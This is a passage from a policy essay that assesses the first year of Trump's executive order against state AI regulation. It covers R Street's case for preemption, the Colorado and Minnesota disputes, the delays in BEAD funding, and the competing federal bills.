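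Much of the opposition came from the right. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida responded with alarm to reports of the order. More than 280 state lawmakers from both parties and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had urged Congress in 2025 not to ban state AI regulation. Brandon Guffey, a Republican legislator in South Carolina, agreed that states shouldn't overregulate but said that the federal government had no right "to take away my right to protect my constituents". The Consumer Federation of America (2026) noted in comments to the FTC that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, announced in November 2025 that its polling showed Americans "overwhelmingly oppose" federal preemption. The poll and Guffey's complaint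 also count against preemption by Congress, which is R Street's long-term goal.

Another objection is that the order would remove protections without replacing them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025) concedes that a patchwork of state laws is hard on national companies, but argues that the order leaves them in "legal limbo", unsure which laws they can ignore. It predicts that this will favor companies with large legal teams, whereas R Street expects small firms to benefit. R Street replies that generally applicable laws would remain. That is a good answer for fraud or job discrimination, which were illegal before AI, but it is less convincing for SB 53, because ordinary consumer law probably wouldn't require a frontier developer to publish its safety protocols.

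Richards adds that people adopt technology when they trust it, and that state laws on data security helped make them willing to shop online. He also urges Congress to take time to learn about AI, which is Thierer's reason for a moratorium. Thierer wants to hold off new rules during that time, while Richards wants the states to keep trying them. A pause would show which harms existing law can handle, but it would teach legislators little about which new rules work.

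In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) takes a position between theirs. He grants that premature state rules can lock in a bad approach, and that the federal government should ideally lead on frontier AI. But he compares the moratorium to dividing authority over electricity within a few years of its invention, when nobody could have foreseen the need for rules on buried power lines or licensed electricians. He proposes that Congress preempt narrow types of state law as it adopts federal rules on the same subjects, for example by replacing state whistleblower laws with a federal one.

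The Center for American Progress thinks the order works mainly by threat. A state might eventually win in court, but only after months or years of legal costs and withheld money. Bullock expects poorer Republican states to feel this most, and quotes the conservative writers Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who said during the moratorium fight that California and New York could "afford to take a pass" on BEAD money. R Street describes the order as an attempt to "discourage" state overreach, so it agrees with critics that the order works by deterrence. They disagree over whether a president should deter laws that no court has found unlawful. A legislature afraid of losing broadband money may also drop a sensible bill along with a bad one. The Brennan Center, by contrast, dismisses the order as "little more than political theater", and by June 2026 ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI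 regulations* (2026) found states increasingly regulating AI anyway.

### Are child safety and data center laws exempt?

Shortly before the order's release, Sacks wrote that preemption would not apply to child safety or to local decisions about data centers, and that these concerns "are protected". The Center for American Progress and Bullock disagree. The order's text supports them, because the exemptions in section 8(b) restrict only the recommendation to Congress, not lawsuits or funding decisions. The Center for American Progress adds that section 4 singles out laws affecting truthful outputs, so the administration could easily have exempted child safety there.

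Sacks's explanation was also narrower than his assurance. He said "generally applicable" laws protecting children online would remain in effect, which doesn't clearly cover a law written specifically for AI chatbots.

Some right-leaning commentators reply that officials will choose to leave child safety laws alone. That prediction may well be right, since few politicians would want to fight over such a law. But Bullock points out that "child safety" is a loose category, and that states could amend many of the laws the White House dislikes so that they focus on children. Officials would then have to decide which laws count as child safety laws, and the order gives states no way to hold them to Sacks's promise.

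### Thierer on Biden's executive order

In March 2024, Thierer testified about President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) at a House hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". Under the heading "AI Policy by Executive Fiat is Bad Policy", he agreed with critics that the order stretched executive power "well beyond statutory limits". He complained that Biden had turned the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law for encouraging production, into a regulatory tool, and had pushed the FTC to police AI more aggressively without express authority from Congress. He also cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general objected to centralized federal control of AI.

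R Street could answer that Biden's order put duties on companies, whereas Trump's targets state rules that burden them. This explains a good deal, since Thierer has consistently wanted less regulation of AI and asked Congress to preempt state laws in the same 2024 testimony. The task force also fits his earlier principle fairly well, because it sues under existing law and creates no new federal rule.

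That answer is weaker for the rest of the order. In 2024, Thierer objected partly to burdens on companies, but also to agencies acting without authority from Congress. The second objection applies whether an agency is regulating a company or displacing a state law. The FCC's disclosure standard, if adopted, would also put duties on companies. When Biden's Commerce Department tried to make frontier developers report to it, it could at least cite an information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act. Bullock knows of no comparable power for the FCC.

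R Street repeated the principle in December 2025, when it warned agencies against acting without clear statutory authorization. In 2024, Thierer had applied the principle to specific parts of Biden's order, but in 2025 the agencies R Street criticized by name were the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration, neither of which Trump's order mentions.

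## What the first year showed about the disagreement

### How large is the patchwork?

R Street's case for preemption relies partly on a count of almost 1,200 state AI bills. David Sacks used the same round number in early 2026, when he complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions". But most bills never become law, and most state AI laws don't regulate AI companies.

Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, has the most useful breakdown. Using figures from the legislative tracker MultiState.ai, it reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, or 12%. Only 26 of the 136 directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also reviewed 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found 33 with rules specifically for developers, deployers or both. That is also 12%, but of laws rather than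 bills, and the 33 include laws that cover only companies using AI.

The remaining laws include 82 on deepfakes, 85 on government's own use of AI or on committees to study it, and 43 budget measures, with some laws in more than one category. One of them concerns Hawaii's program to forecast wildfires with AI. The Institute for Family Studies objects to broad preemption, so it has an interest in a low number. But *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology policy group, also describes the vast majority of the 2025 bills as harmless.

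The number of bills kept growing after the order. More than 1,500 were under consideration by mid-June 2026, according to *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The briefing cites a Stanford University report that puts the number of AI laws passed in 2025 at 150, though the count depends on what qualifies as an AI law.

| Measure | Period | Number | Source |
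|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills that legislators introduced | 2025 | 1,136 | Hayden, from MultiState.ai |
| Bills that became law | 2025 | 136 | Hayden, from MultiState.ai |
| Laws that directly regulate AI companies | 2025 | 26 | Hayden |
| AI-related laws in the memo's own review | 2023–2025 | 276 | Hayden |
| Laws with rules specifically for developers or deployers | 2023–2025 | 33, in 12 states | Hayden |
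| AI bills under consideration | 2026, to mid-June | More than 1,500 | Goodwin |

In 2025, legislators introduced more than 40 bills for every law that directly regulated AI companies. The figure of 1,200 is therefore a very poor guide to how many laws a company has to obey.

R Street's argument doesn't depend on a large number of state laws, however. If developers build one model to satisfy the strictest large state, a single law can affect the whole country. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, which introduces a ranking of the ten worst ideas in AI policy, treats the speed at which bad ideas spread from state to state as more worrying than the volume of bills.

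Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, are an example of that spread. California and New York passed them in 2025. Another 14 states enacted similar laws in 2026, eight of them under full Republican control (Tech Policy Press, 2026). R Street would call this contagion, while Hayden reads the same kind of pattern as an emerging consensus about what Americans want from AI regulation. Both descriptions fit, and the bipartisan support makes it harder to blame the patchwork on a few Democratic states.

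These laws differ in their details. California requires chatbots to repeat at intervals that they aren't human, while Maine requires a disclosure only where a reasonable customer might be misled. Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). A company could probably satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. That would cost money, but the laws don't contradict each other in a way that would rule out a single national product.

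It is unclear how much differing state rules cost companies. On 28 January 2026, more than 40 groups told Congress in a letter that these differences raise compliance costs, which companies pass on to consumers. Thierer signed for R Street. The letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), doesn't estimate those costs. An estimate for a typical start-up would help R Street's case more than another count of bills.

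### Can executive pressure restrain the states?

The Justice Department established the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day before its deadline. The Commerce Department was due to publish an evaluation of state laws and issue a notice on BEAD funding by 11 March, but it had done neither by 22 June (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The evaluation was supposed to guide the task force (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026).

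The FTC missed the same deadline, and Commerce's delay also held up the FCC's proceeding on a disclosure standard. Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had acted on time.

The delay weakened the funding threat, which Bullock had considered the part of the order most likely to influence legislators. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators on 22 April that he hoped to finish guidance on the leftover BEAD money within two months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026). On 30 June, Arielle Roth, head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, promised the guidance "this summer", Roll Call reported in *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

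In early September NTIA assigned some of the remaining $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service, then said further guidance wasn't coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). A bipartisan group of six senators was still asking for that guidance on 30 September (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

States with and without AI laws were all waiting for this money, so repealing an AI law would not have released it. Some legislators may still have held back on AI bills for fear of losing their state's share later. But the administration can't credibly reward compliant states until it tells them how they may spend the money, and whatever it spends on construction leaves less to withhold.

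#### Colorado

Colorado is the administration's clearest success. On 9 April xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing its 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. Two weeks later the Justice Department intervened against the act, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A federal court fully blocked enforcement three days later.

State lawmakers then advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower framework. On 22 June, Jung expected Governor Polis to sign it. By 13 July the original regulations were "already repealed", according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

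Jung counts this as the task force's first win. But the state agreed to the pause, so the quick halt is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a state were determined to defend its law. The department also relied on a company that was already suing, and Jung expects the department to have more trouble in cases it brings alone.

Colorado officials were already trying to change the act before Trump signed the order. Legislators tried to rework it at Polis's urging in a special session in 2025 but agreed only to postpone enforcement to June 2026, as Hayden recounts. So the legislature already had a deadline and a governor who wanted a narrower law. xAI also could have sued without the order.

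The order probably made Colorado give way sooner. The attorney general agreed to xAI's request on the day of the federal intervention, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, though he might have agreed anyway because the act's future was in doubt. Colorado's experience therefore supports R Street's modest claim that the order could put "partial guardrails" on state regulation. It is much weaker evidence that federal pressure can sway a state whose leaders support its law.

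On 1 July the FTC also proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons, and invited comments until the end of the month. The FTC argued that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. Sequeira says the FTC meant the repealed regulations, while PPC Land (2026) says it meant the revised act.

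The FTC's proposal is guidance rather than a rule, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so it could not by itself stop Colorado from enforcing a law. It could still influence companies, because a developer that changed its model to comply with a state law would have to consider whether the FTC might accuse it of deception. EFF and its allies warned in a joint comment that such a vague statement would invite "jawboning", or informal government pressure on developers.

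#### Minnesota

Despite the order, Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to make nude or sexual images of real people. Both chambers passed the ban almost unanimously, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect. A judge denied the company's request to block it, according to an NBC News story linked in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

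In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department cited the order and argued that Minnesota's definition of an "intimate part" was broader than the one in federal law and could cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security.

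The swimming pool example is a fair criticism of the drafting, if the department reads the definition correctly. But a state law can be broader than a federal one without conflicting with it, and the filing's national security argument is hard to connect to fake nude pictures.

Attorney General Keith Ellison moved to dismiss xAI's suit the next day and cited the record of Grok, the company's chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

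This case also bears on Sacks's assurance that preemption would not apply to child safety. Minnesota's ban protects adults as well as children, so officials could say that it isn't a child safety law. But the filing weakens the prediction that the administration would leave such laws alone.

#### Other states

Many legislatures kept regulating AI despite the order. According to the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), 13 states enacted or substantially updated AI laws between its previous monthly bulletin and 30 April. Washington, for example, required companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. Eight Republican-run states also regulated chatbots. The order may still have deterred more regulation than the list of new laws suggests, because nobody can count the bills that legislators dropped or weakened for fear of it.

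Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department created another AI task force in November. The new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. It doesn't appear to change the role of the AI Litigation Task Force, which is to challenge state laws, but it suggests that the department's interest in AI had widened beyond the concerns of the December order.

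### Did the order lead to a national law?

On 20 March 2026 the White House released the legislative recommendation that section 8 of the order required, titled a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and advised Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator.

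R Street had been asking for something like this all year. The January letter that Thierer signed called for temporary preemption while Congress worked on a lasting framework, much like the learning period he originally proposed. It praised Trump's foresight on AI but didn't mention the order.

The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* called the framework "a sensible basis for AI governance going forward". R Street accepted partial preemption focused on frontier models, much as Thierer had proposed in September 2025. But it warned that the framework's recommendations on online safety, copyright and free speech would need careful work to respect the First Amendment.

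#### Senator Blackburn's bill

Marsha Blackburn, who had led the Senate's removal of the moratorium in 2025, released her own proposal a few days before the framework. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would preempt state laws that conflict with it, and she said it aimed "to solve the patchwork of state laws". R Street said the 291-page bill "must be wholly rejected". It objected to the bill's new mandates, open-ended liability and provisions that, in its view, came close to nationalizing AI labs.

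Hayden preferred Blackburn's approach because it would let states keep or enact stronger protections for children and consumers. That would leave part of the patchwork of state laws in place, which is a reasonable ground for R Street to dislike the bill. But most of R Street's objections concerned the federal rules themselves. R Street, then, wants a single national standard only if it is also a light one, a preference Thierer has always been open about. Many supporters of state regulation would likewise accept preemption more readily if the federal rules were strong.

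#### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The most detailed attempt at a compromise came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June they released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, the act would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how companies deploy and use the models.

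According to a document from Trahan's office, Congress would, for example, override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations of the safety requirements.

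The draft is closer than the 2025 moratorium was to Thierer's distinction between building AI and using it. A company that trains one model for the whole country would get one set of rules for three years. Most chatbot laws would probably survive. A state's rules for employers that use hiring software probably would too, so Thierer would not get the ban he wanted on state-mandated bias audits.

Many critics thought even this went too far. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state AI law into a federal ceiling. A House commission on AI would not accept the draft as a basis for dialogue, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, rejected every attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly", in favor of state authority.

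Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell proposed a less direct approach in their Future of AI Innovation Act. It would write CAISI into law and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation, which would implicitly displace state laws. That seems optimistic, because a court would need a good reason to conclude that voluntary practices leave no room for state requirements.

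#### Thierer's complaint about the administration

By June, Thierer had become less comfortable with the administration. Early that month, Trump signed a separate executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. After what press reports described as the forced takedown of Fable, an Anthropic model, Thierer told Politico that there had been a "vibe shift" in the administration and that its priority now appeared to be "taking down Anthropic", according to the excerpt in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He said the vetting of models was "not voluntary at all" and objected to officials making politically unfavored companies withdraw their products.

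Thierer's complaint was about federal control of AI companies, and he did not withdraw R Street's support for the December order. But it answers part of the charge that he objects to executive overreach only under Democrats. It also exposes a risk in moving authority over frontier models from the states to Washington. A federal government with sole authority could punish a disfavored developer nationwide, which a state can't easily do. Thierer would reply that Congress should limit what federal officials can do, which is another reason he needs a statute.

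#### Congress after the elections

By the fall, no such statute was close to passing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI labs "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate congressional action, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs.

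Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the result won't end the patchwork of state AI laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute sees an opening for light regulation, because members of the new Congress want AI rules but any bill has to survive Trump's veto.

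That would be a good outcome for R Street. Deadlock is at least as likely. A preemption bill now needs enough regulation for Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote and little enough for Trump to sign it. The Obernolte-Trahan draft probably comes closest, but it had already met strong Democratic opposition when Republicans controlled the House.
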